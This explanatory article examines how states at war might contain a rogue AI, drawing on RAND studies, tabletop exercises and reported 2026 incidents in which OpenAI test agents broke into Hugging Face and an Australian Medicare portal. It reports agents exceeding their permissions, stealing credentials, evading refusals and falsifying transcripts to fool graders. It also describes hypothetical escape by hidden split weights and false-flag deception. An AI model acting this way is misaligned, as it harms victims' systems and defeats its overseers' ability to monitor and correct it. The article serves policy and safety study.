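# Joint containment of a rogue AI by states in open conflict

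## What joint containment would ask of states at war

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and every government. Containing it means denying it the computers, networks or power it runs on, so that it cannot spread or act. To contain a rogue AI jointly, states in open conflict (armed hostilities, declared or not) would exchange information about it and coordinate the timing of their measures while their forces kept fighting. No state has ever had to try this, so the evidence comes from smaller AI incidents, simulations and older cases in which enemies cooperated in limited ways.

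Researchers usually call this danger "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, which the review gives as a case of misbehaviour, falls far short of this definition. Loss of control would require a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave it the access and opportunity to do so.

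Experts disagree about whether this could happen. Some think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems could not bring about a loss of control. For example, they could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers, although in one laboratory study a model did copy what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. In July 2026, after the report was published, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. Still, surviving a determined shutdown in several countries would be much harder than breaking out of a test. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026)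 warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated, and that evidence for one step in a scenario does not support the steps after it.

### Why one state could not do it alone

If a rogue AI established copies in several countries, no government would have legal authority over all the machines running them. Gruetzemacher (2026) concludes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a single nation could manage a major incident of this kind only with other states' cooperation or by violating their sovereignty.

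In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. One is shutting down the global internet, which he thinks is unlikely to be fully effective. Another is "tool AI", meaning specialized programs that would hunt down the rogue AI, or multiply so fast that they left it without enough computing resources. He calls these programs speculative and notes that they might themselves escape control.

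The remaining measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding nuclear warheads in space to damage electronics on the ground. One well-placed warhead would produce strong fields over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads, exploded at intervals to let the atmosphere recover. Buildings would shield many of the computers. Unless the United States had first given other governments a credible explanation, the operation would look like a preemptive nuclear strike.

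War makes each of these options worse, though Vermeer was not writing about a country already at war. An enemy that found a foreign hunter program on its servers would have good reason to treat it as a cyberattack, whatever the program was hunting. Vermeer's conclusion that states need to coordinate and plan before a crisis is persuasive, but it comes from a small circle of specialists. Gruetzemacher, who builds on the paper in his own framework, was one of its peer reviewers.

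### Detection, attribution and warning

Before states can contain a rogue AI, someone has to detect it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found that detection depends on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. Models may behave differently in tests than in use. If a developer has published a model openly, people can modify and run it with hardly any oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming (the covert pursuit of goals behind an appearance of obedience), manipulation and deception. A developer with full records of a model's behaviour has some chance of spotting these, but a foreign government looking at strange traffic on its power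 grid has much less.

In wartime, each side could easily hold only one of the two kinds of evidence. For example, a company in one state trained the model and holds the logs, while hospitals and railways in the other state suffer the damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a peacetime version of this problem, in which no single actor can see both how a danger arose and what harm it did. States at war cannot simply ask each other for the evidence they lack.

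The next problem is attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack. In a war, the enemy is the obvious suspect. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that military doctrine is badly prepared for other possibilities. It says that defense planning concentrates on human adversaries, whether or not they serve a state, and calls the omission of self-directed AI a blind spot. It also lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail. RAND has rehearsed this problem in simulated meetings of senior US officials, who had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

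The victim badly needs to know whether the enemy government ordered the attack. The enemy government knows, but the victim has little reason to believe its denial, because it would also deny an attack it had ordered. It could back the denial with records of the same AI attacking the enemy's own networks, but those records would show the victim where the enemy's defenses had failed and how closely it was watching. If the rogue AI began as one side's cyberweapon and then escaped its operators' control, the victim would correctly identify where it came from but wrongly believe that the state that built it was still directing it. That state would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

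A government then has to decide when its evidence is good enough to warn the enemy. Nobody has settled this even for friendly institutions in peacetime. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting, and that governments, developers and others agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. A shared threshold would matter more between enemies, since each would otherwise suspect the other of raising or lowering its own threshold to suit its military campaign.

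Gomez and colleagues have drafted what such thresholds might look like. Their eight criteria, applied in sequence, sort an incident into one of three outcomes: escalation to international coordination, an alert that calls for support or shared information, or no international response. One criterion escalates a case immediately if the developer has lost control of a system or its weights have leaked, even if no one has been harmed yet. Another is whether containment needs coordination across borders. Both suit the wartime problem well. But an earlier criterion excludes whatever existing regulation exempts, and military AI is the main example. When the team tested the criteria on ten incidents, the earlier criterion excluded one involving military AI targeting, and a case of misalignment in an autonomous agent led only to an alert. Sharing information is part of the milder response, but it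 may already be the hardest thing for two states at war to do.

Existing law is even slower. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act defines nearly all "serious incidents" as ones where harm has already happened, and that California's SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They argue for earlier escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single actor can see the whole chain of events. A rogue AI spreading between two countries at war would meet all three conditions.

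A warning also reveals to the enemy which networks are in trouble and, perhaps, which are about to shut down. The sender does not know whether the enemy has the same problem or will simply exploit the information. Working out the wording from scratch during fighting would take too long. Chatham House, the London policy institute, expects complete improvisation to be too slow for an AI crisis. It recommends that international institutions prepare tools in advance, along with channels between technical experts and policymakers, but concedes that using them would still depend on political will at the time.

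### Containment and neutralization

The most detailed account of what happens after the warning is Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026. It first distinguishes adversarial from accidental loss of control. In an adversarial loss of control, the AI system works against human control and adapts to attempts to stop it. An accidental one involves no such opponent and might occur because many AI agents interact faster than humans can supervise them, or because a society depends on AI so heavily that it can no longer agree to switch it off.

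For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which automatically slow or separate systems and then reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against an adversarial AI, he recommends a series of deliberate, escalating steps. Each step requires authorization at a higher level than the last and stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes.

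| Class | Severity of the incident | Adversarial: escalating steps | Accidental: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not justify serious restrictions on infrastructure; measures reach one facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off computing environments, points at which a human must approve |
| 1 | Justifies serious restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying compute, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of compute |
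| 2 | Justifies widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions, separation of infrastructure across borders |

Compute here means the chips and data centers that AI systems run on. International coordination appears in the middle row of the adversarial column, so hostile states would need each other's help well before the worst case.

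The measures target the infrastructure the AI depends on. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds, ordered roughly by how much damage a shutdown would do to everyone else: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. An AI would need all five to operate globally, but some of them alone could keep it running locally or regionally. If a state at war shuts down every data center on its own territory, the AI could still run in those its enemy keeps powered.

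States at war would also have to act quickly. The framework describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has broken free but still depends on a small number of identifiable computers. Two governments could use up that window arguing over which of them launched the attack. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. Gruetzemacher, however, would require extremely high confidence before anyone cut off power, and admits that such confidence may not come quickly.

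Containment leaves the AI in place, and neutralization is the further job of removing it and its copies so that systems can safely come back on. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting the measures before finishing that job essentially returns the situation to where it stood before containment. In his thought experiment, the rogue AI splits its weights into pieces before containment and hides them on a large number of consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and other communications. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their measures, the program issues a prepared prompt and the pieces start working together again, slowly but well enough. The scenario assumes that the AI had already obtained the credentials for all those devices, which would take long planning and considerable skill.

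The same mechanism could also operate between enemies, if one state cleaned its systems thoroughly, reconnected, and picked the AI up again from a neighbour that had only contained it. The neighbour would know which machines had held copies and what it had done to them, but it might prefer not to say, particularly if some belonged to its army. Gruetzemacher mentions a more certain remedy, replacing the network and computing equipment outright, but doubts that anyone would choose it unless the damage already approached an existential scale. A country that needs its industry for a war seems even less likely to do so.

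### Checking the enemy's work and restoring service

Gruetzemacher says he has left out detection, verification and geopolitics, and he calls the missing discussion of international coordination one of the framework's most significant limitations. For states at war, these omitted topics are most of the problem. He also argues that a response should still function when detection and verification are working poorly. That is reasonable advice for a company deciding whether to cut off its own servers, but it is harder for a government at war to accept, because each shutdown over a false alarm would give its opponent an opening.

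A state that switched off its data centers would want proof that its enemy had done the same. But the enemy decides who enters its facilities, and only it has a complete list of them. Outsiders can monitor network traffic, but a data center that sends none over the public internet could still be running a military system on a private line. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments share more information and keep track of compute. That would give inspectors a list to start from, but a state at war would probably regard the same list as a set of targets.

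The two governments would also have to decide when to restore service. Gruetzemacher expects that outages lasting days could cause severe shocks to supply chains, and that the loss of power could endanger medical care, food and water. The harm would grow until the AI was neutralized, so both governments would be under pressure to restart early. Neither would know the other's restart date, and the one that restarted first would recover its communications and logistics while the other's were still down. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have confirmed that the threat is gone. Two enemies could in principle agree to do this on the same day, but each would have to trust the other's account of what it had switched on.

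### Joint and parallel containment

Hostile states might be able to contain a rogue AI without fully cooperating. In parallel containment, each state acts only on its own territory, without a joint command, and neither has to open its data centers or hand over its logs to the other. Joint containment also requires them to exchange information and coordinate their timing. Gruetzemacher proposes "pre-negotiated protocols" for separating infrastructure across borders. These are part of joint containment, and enemies would need to have negotiated them before the war.

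Parallel containment can start from plans that states make for their own reasons. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has extended to AI emergencies a four-stage response system that China already used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents, but that much of the technical work remains. A state can make such a plan without any foreign government's consent, and if two enemies each had one, each could act on it with little trust in the other.

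They would still have to act at about the same time. Two governments with different evidence and thresholds might shut down weeks apart, and copies of the AI could then spread from the country that waited back to the one that had finished. A single message giving the reason for a shutdown and the expected restart date would remove much of that risk, but the enemy would then know when to expect the outage. Neither belligerent could reach copies in countries outside the war, however well they timed their own measures.

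## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, attacked other organizations' computers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was training or testing these agents and had not told them to attack anyone outside the company. In the two best-documented cases, the agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

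The affected companies and governments were at peace with one another, and all of them eventually cooperated. Two enemy states would struggle to notice, trace and report such attacks in the same time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to holding administrator access across several groups of servers. They also took credentials and four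 private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through its AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When it then published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack but not which model the agents ran on.

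OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the intruder had taken its data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. About five and a half hours later, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs, still seeing no connection with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account.

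OpenAI publicly admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible for the breach. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Attribution took about a day once the two companies compared their findings. Two states at war could make the same comparison, but the victim would have to tell its enemy which credentials it had lost.

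OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal server, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' activity had taken the server down, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They rebuilt the server, the tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

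The monitoring had raised an alert on June 27, one day after agents first obtained administrator access, but OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule for when such an alert should end a test. Somani and colleagues had pointed out a similar gap a year earlier.

### Who held the evidence

OpenAI published its report on August 26. The same day, three outside researchers working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. The researchers could read the agents' step-by-step reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, and found that agents recognized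 the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched, but could not determine who was running it. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted by the link blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. The company recovered them from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox, a separate environment for running programs. A victim can therefore obtain some of the attacker's own records if the attacker has worked from machines outside its home network.

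The victim, Hugging Face, also had trouble analysing the evidence it did have. It first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly published weights, on its own computers. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. A country at war has a further reason to do so, since it might lose access to foreign companies' models altogether.

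Hugging Face closed its own systems on July 13, but it had no way to stop the agents. Much of the attack had already died down on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Other agents kept running at OpenAI, and on July 19 some of them gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud systems. They also read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

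Some agents had also tampered with their transcripts. They wrongly assumed that an automated grader would search these for signs of cheating, so they developed ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out having missed more skilful ones. OpenAI's report, however, states that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and Wijk and colleagues do not discuss the difference because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

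The tampering made the inquiry's main findings less certain but did not overturn them, and there were other reasons for doubt. OpenAI made the copy of the message board on July 20, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but were not confident that they would have caught them. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information.

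The two investigations described the motive differently, even though the agents' reasoning was available. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked. Hugging Face could tolerate that disagreement, but a government deciding whether to retaliate would find it harder to accept. Its investigators would also be unlikely to get six days inside an enemy company.

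### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI model was looking up figures on Australian health spending when Medicare's statistics portal refused some of its requests. The model got around the refusals. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI said the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

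The late warning caused more anger than the damage did. OpenAI learned of the access in August, during a review it had begun because of the Hugging Face attack. It notified the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a publicly listed address, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. That was 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI discovered it.

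The warning then moved slowly through the government. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and read the email on September 11, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, reported the matter to the national cyber security centre on September 15, and the responsible minister heard of it on September 17. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on September 23. He said he had learned of it only the weekend before, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*.

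OpenAI found the access while reviewing its own training incidents, The Straits Times reports, and alerted the Australian government by email. Australia had the server but no particular reason to investigate it, and the decisive evidence, OpenAI's record of what its model had done there, was in another country.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he blamed staff for the way OpenAI gave notice, saying they had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That explanation is plausible, and it means that a warning between friendly countries took weeks even though no one had a military reason to suppress it.

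Outsiders sometimes find such incidents. Engadget reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, identified earlier attempts by OpenAI agents to get into a University of New Mexico digital library and Data USA, a public data site. Both attempts took place in late May and appear to have failed. Nobody yet knows the full number of incidents, because OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025.

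### Measured delays and the new emergency rules

The intervals below come from the dates that OpenAI, Hugging Face and the press accounts of the Medicare case have given.

| What happened | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the Hugging Face attack until the victim cut the agents off | July 11 to July 13 | 2 days |
| From the start of the attack until OpenAI connected it with its own agents | July 11 to July 20 | 9 days |
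| From the first alert traced to ExploitGym until OpenAI began shutting the test down for good | June 27 to July 19 | 22 days |
| From the Medicare access until OpenAI's email | June 18 to September 10 | 84 days |
| From the email until the responsible minister heard of it | September 10 to September 17 | 7 days |

The victim that noticed its own intrusion reacted within days. The longest delay came where only the developer knew what had happened.

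OpenAI has since changed its emergency response. It is extending a system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the responders on June 27 would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

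OpenAI says its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It makes that claim with knowledge of the incident, and an unfamiliar one would be harder to catch. Some later evidence suggests that warnings have become faster. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, and that it would now notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. Forty-eight hours would be a large improvement on 84 days, though this is a single case reported by the company itself.

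Kwon also said that OpenAI would support a framework for mandatory disclosure. None of this settles what a developer should do when the victim is in a country that the developer's government is fighting. The developer might detect the problem within minutes, but its government might forbid it to notify the victim.

### How far these cases fall short of a loss of control

Neither incident was a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but their models ran on computers OpenAI controlled, and the company could stop them once its staff decided to. OpenAI describes stolen data and credentials, but no copy of a model running outside the company. The agents were trying to pass tests or look up statistics, not to establish themselves elsewhere, and an agent stopped when its run ended.

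OpenAI was slow to respond. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, but responders only began stopping the runs on July 19. With a more determined system, Gruetzemacher's "self-exfiltration window", the period when an escaped system still depends on a few identifiable computers, could have closed during those eleven days.

Stopping the first group of agents did not remove the access they had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found secret keys that the earlier agents had stored on the internal server, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI later rebuilt the compromised group of servers, along with its database and storage.

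Finding every copy of the models took longer still. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down. On July 29 they shut down another, lightly used version that they had found only later. OpenAI missed it at first even though it controlled the systems, had the records and had every reason to search thoroughly. A government could likewise be mistaken when it told its enemy in good faith that it had switched off every copy of a rogue AI.

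## RAND's simulated rogue AI attack

OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents, in a case where nobody died and no government suspected an enemy. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise simulated a far worse situation. Players had to advise the US president on a deadly cyberattack that might have come from China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times with different players over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published their findings that October.

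Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. RAND designed the format for 10 to 16 players, and these runs had 11 to 14 each, for a total of 50. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Some players had held such posts, but 33 of the 50 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials.

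In the first turn, the players learn of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but the government cannot tell who is responsible. The players discuss military options against suspected states and whether to shut down digital systems.

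The second turn is set a week later. The players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

### Incompatible responses

Every group discussed who was behind the attack, because the players' response depended on the answer. If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilize quickly to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The players saw that the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while also asking it to cooperate closely.

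If a rogue AI was responsible, mobilizing against China would probably destroy the cooperation needed to respond to it, but if China really had attacked, offering to cooperate would give it time to strike again. Fear of further attacks also made the players favour more aggressive responses. This is dangerous when the attacker is unknown, because an AI that keeps spreading will keep causing new attacks, and each will strengthen the case for hitting the wrong target.

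The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A state at war could do all of this on its own territory without first establishing who had attacked it. Its enemy might still mistake the strengthening of military command systems for preparation for an offensive.

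Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down machines on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they expected to need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and ran those systems. They also expected the government to depend on AI companies for technical expertise and on network owners for information about what the AI was doing. In two runs, players considered how the public would react, and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous.

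### Contact with Beijing

Once the players knew that an AI was responsible, all four groups concluded they needed international cooperation, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, opened before any crisis, so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat and could coordinate their response in an emergency. They also wanted diplomatic plans they could put into action quickly, because the scenario left too little time to negotiate new arrangements.

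Players in one run noted that the rogue AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the United States would need separate equipment it could trust to communicate reliably with foreign governments. The problem would be worse between enemies, since each government would have to rule out that the AI was impersonating the other.

The players still treated China as a rival. They worried that it or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter that. A government can warn a rival against aggression and ask for its help at the same time, but the two messages must be consistent. Smith and colleagues report that the players wished they had the back channel, but do not describe any message the players drafted for it or any decision about which evidence to share.

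*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that dealt more directly with sharing intelligence. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. One of the main topics was whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or widely, including with potential adversaries. Participants also found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun. The case was easier than a rogue AI in wartime because the culprits were criminals and the potential adversaries were not under suspicion.

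### One government at the table

Nobody in the Robot Insurgency exercise played the Chinese government, so when the American players decided to cooperate with Beijing, no one could refuse, doubt their account or demand proof. The exercise therefore provides some evidence of what Americans would want from China in such a crisis, but none of what China would do.

The scenario also started in peacetime, and the players learned in the second turn that an AI was acting alone. Real investigators would have to work this out for themselves and then persuade their government. RAND recorded the discussions and looked for common themes, but did not test whether any response would have stopped the AI. It ran the exercise only four times, with small changes to the scenario between runs, while its later exercise on an AI-generated virus had ten runs and 119 participants.

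Smith and colleagues say they may run the scenario again with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. That would show whether good evidence changes people's minds, though a better test would also have a second team play the suspected government and decide what to reveal.

Simulations closer to war have tended to assume a human enemy. In a 2026 war game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, members of Congress and their staff responded to attacks on American ports, railways and airports while China held a huge military exercise around Taiwan. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, the players were told that intelligence analysts suspected Chinese hackers. The attackers used AI to interfere with logistics and spread misinformation, but none of the attacks in Defense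 One's account came from an AI acting on its own. Officials who train only on scenarios like this one will have little practice considering whether a rogue AI is responsible.

RAND ran its Societal Warfare games seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. The designers had China exploit American anger about AI and then escalate to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Even with a state behind the attacks, players struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond because protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion overlapped so much.

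### How war changes the odds

War makes attribution harder because it changes what investigators expect before they look at any evidence. In an example with invented numbers, a government considers only two explanations for an attack, a rogue AI and an enemy state, and in peacetime thinks them equally likely. War then makes enemy cyberattacks 19 times as frequent, while the rate of rogue AI attacks stays the same. There are now 19 enemy attacks for every rogue AI attack, so the chance that a given attack came from a rogue AI has fallen from 50% to 5%.

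Investigators now find a clue that is ten times likelier to turn up after a rogue AI attack than after an enemy attack. Perhaps the attacker spent most of its effort on machines of no military value. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the government multiplies its prior odds by ten:

- In peacetime, odds of 1 to 1 become 10 to 1, and the probability of a rogue AI rises from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%.
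- In wartime, odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to 10/29, or about 34%.

The same clue that makes a government 91% confident in peacetime that a rogue AI is responsible leaves a government at war thinking its enemy is about twice as likely to be responsible as a rogue AI. To reach 91%, the government at war would need evidence that is 190 times more likely if a rogue AI is responsible than if the enemy is. Several weaker clues could together provide this, if they were independent of one another.

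| Clues, each ten times likelier under a rogue AI | Peacetime probability of a rogue AI | Wartime probability of a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| One | 91% | 34% |
| Two | 99% | 84% |
| Three | 99.9% | 98% |

A government would be reasonable to start from 5% if enemy attacks really had become 19 times as common. The example's weak point is its assumption that war leaves the number of rogue AI attacks unchanged. Armies in a hurry might deploy autonomous systems before testing them properly, which would make accidents more common too. The starting probability would then fall less far, but officials would have to recognize that risk in their own forces as well as in the enemy's.

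The enemy's denial is weak evidence of its innocence. If an innocent government would deny responsibility 99% of the time and a guilty one 95% of the time, a denial is only about 1.04 times as likely from an innocent government, and it raises the wartime probability of innocence from 34% to 35%. An admission that the enemy had built the AI and lost control of it would be stronger evidence, since it would expose the enemy to blame and demands for compensation. But a government that had ordered the attack might make the same admission if it feared retaliation.

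### Evidence an enemy could offer

Only evidence that an attacker would find hard to fake can overcome such a low starting point, and the risk of fakery limits how much even that evidence can prove. Suppose a rogue AI attack would certainly leave a particular trace, and the victim sees a 5% chance that an attacking enemy would have planted the same trace. The trace is then at most 20 times as likely after a rogue AI attack as after an enemy attack, so finding it raises the wartime probability of a rogue AI attack from 5% to at most about 51%. If the victim could reduce the chance that an enemy would have planted the trace to 1%, finding it would raise the probability to as much as 84%. Checking whether evidence is genuine can therefore be worth more than collecting another piece like it.

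Damage to the enemy's own systems is one possible sign that it did not launch the attack. A state seldom wrecks its own power grid to support a lie, and satellites or foreign companies might confirm the outage. But the enemy could switch off a few districts and blame the AI, or sacrifice systems it could spare. In the RAND scenario, the players knew of similar attacks worldwide and still discussed whether China was involved. Even real damage does not completely clear the enemy, because its own weapon might have spread back into its networks.

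The enemy could also hand over a sample of the AI, or of the programs it had left on infected machines, for both sides to test. RAND's players wanted to capture and study versions of the AI for this purpose. If the enemy's sample matched one the victim had captured, and behaved the same way in a sealed laboratory, the victim would know that the same system had attacked both countries. It would not know whether anyone had been giving the system orders, because an attacker could remove the instructions and the means of contacting its operators before handing the sample over. The sample might also be a trap, so the victim would have to examine it on expendable computers.

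A third party's findings would be harder to dismiss. A neutral country with infected machines could report what it had found and when, without relying on either belligerent. But an attacker might have planted traces on those machines, and could pressure the investigators. The investigators might also depend on the company that built the AI, as governments did in the European exercises when they had no independent way to assess FlowGPT.

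These kinds of evidence would be most convincing together, provided they could not all be faked in the same way. An enemy that staged an outage would probably also doctor its samples, so multiplying the two clues as in the table would exaggerate their strength. The neutral country's findings would add more, because the enemy would also have to deceive another government.

The AI might also forge evidence in a false flag operation, copying the enemy's tools and routing its attacks through the enemy's servers so that the enemy appears responsible. A system that can plan ahead would have an obvious reason to try this during a war, since the two governments might then fight each other harder and leave it alone. A victim that had allowed only for deception by the enemy would then distrust the wrong evidence.

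### Solar Sunrise and the Minnesota water attacks

American officials have suspected the wrong culprit before when the country was close to war. In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 Defense Department systems while the United States was sending marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf for a possible attack on Iraq. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), this route and the timing raised the question of an Iraqi cyberattack. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told President Clinton the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

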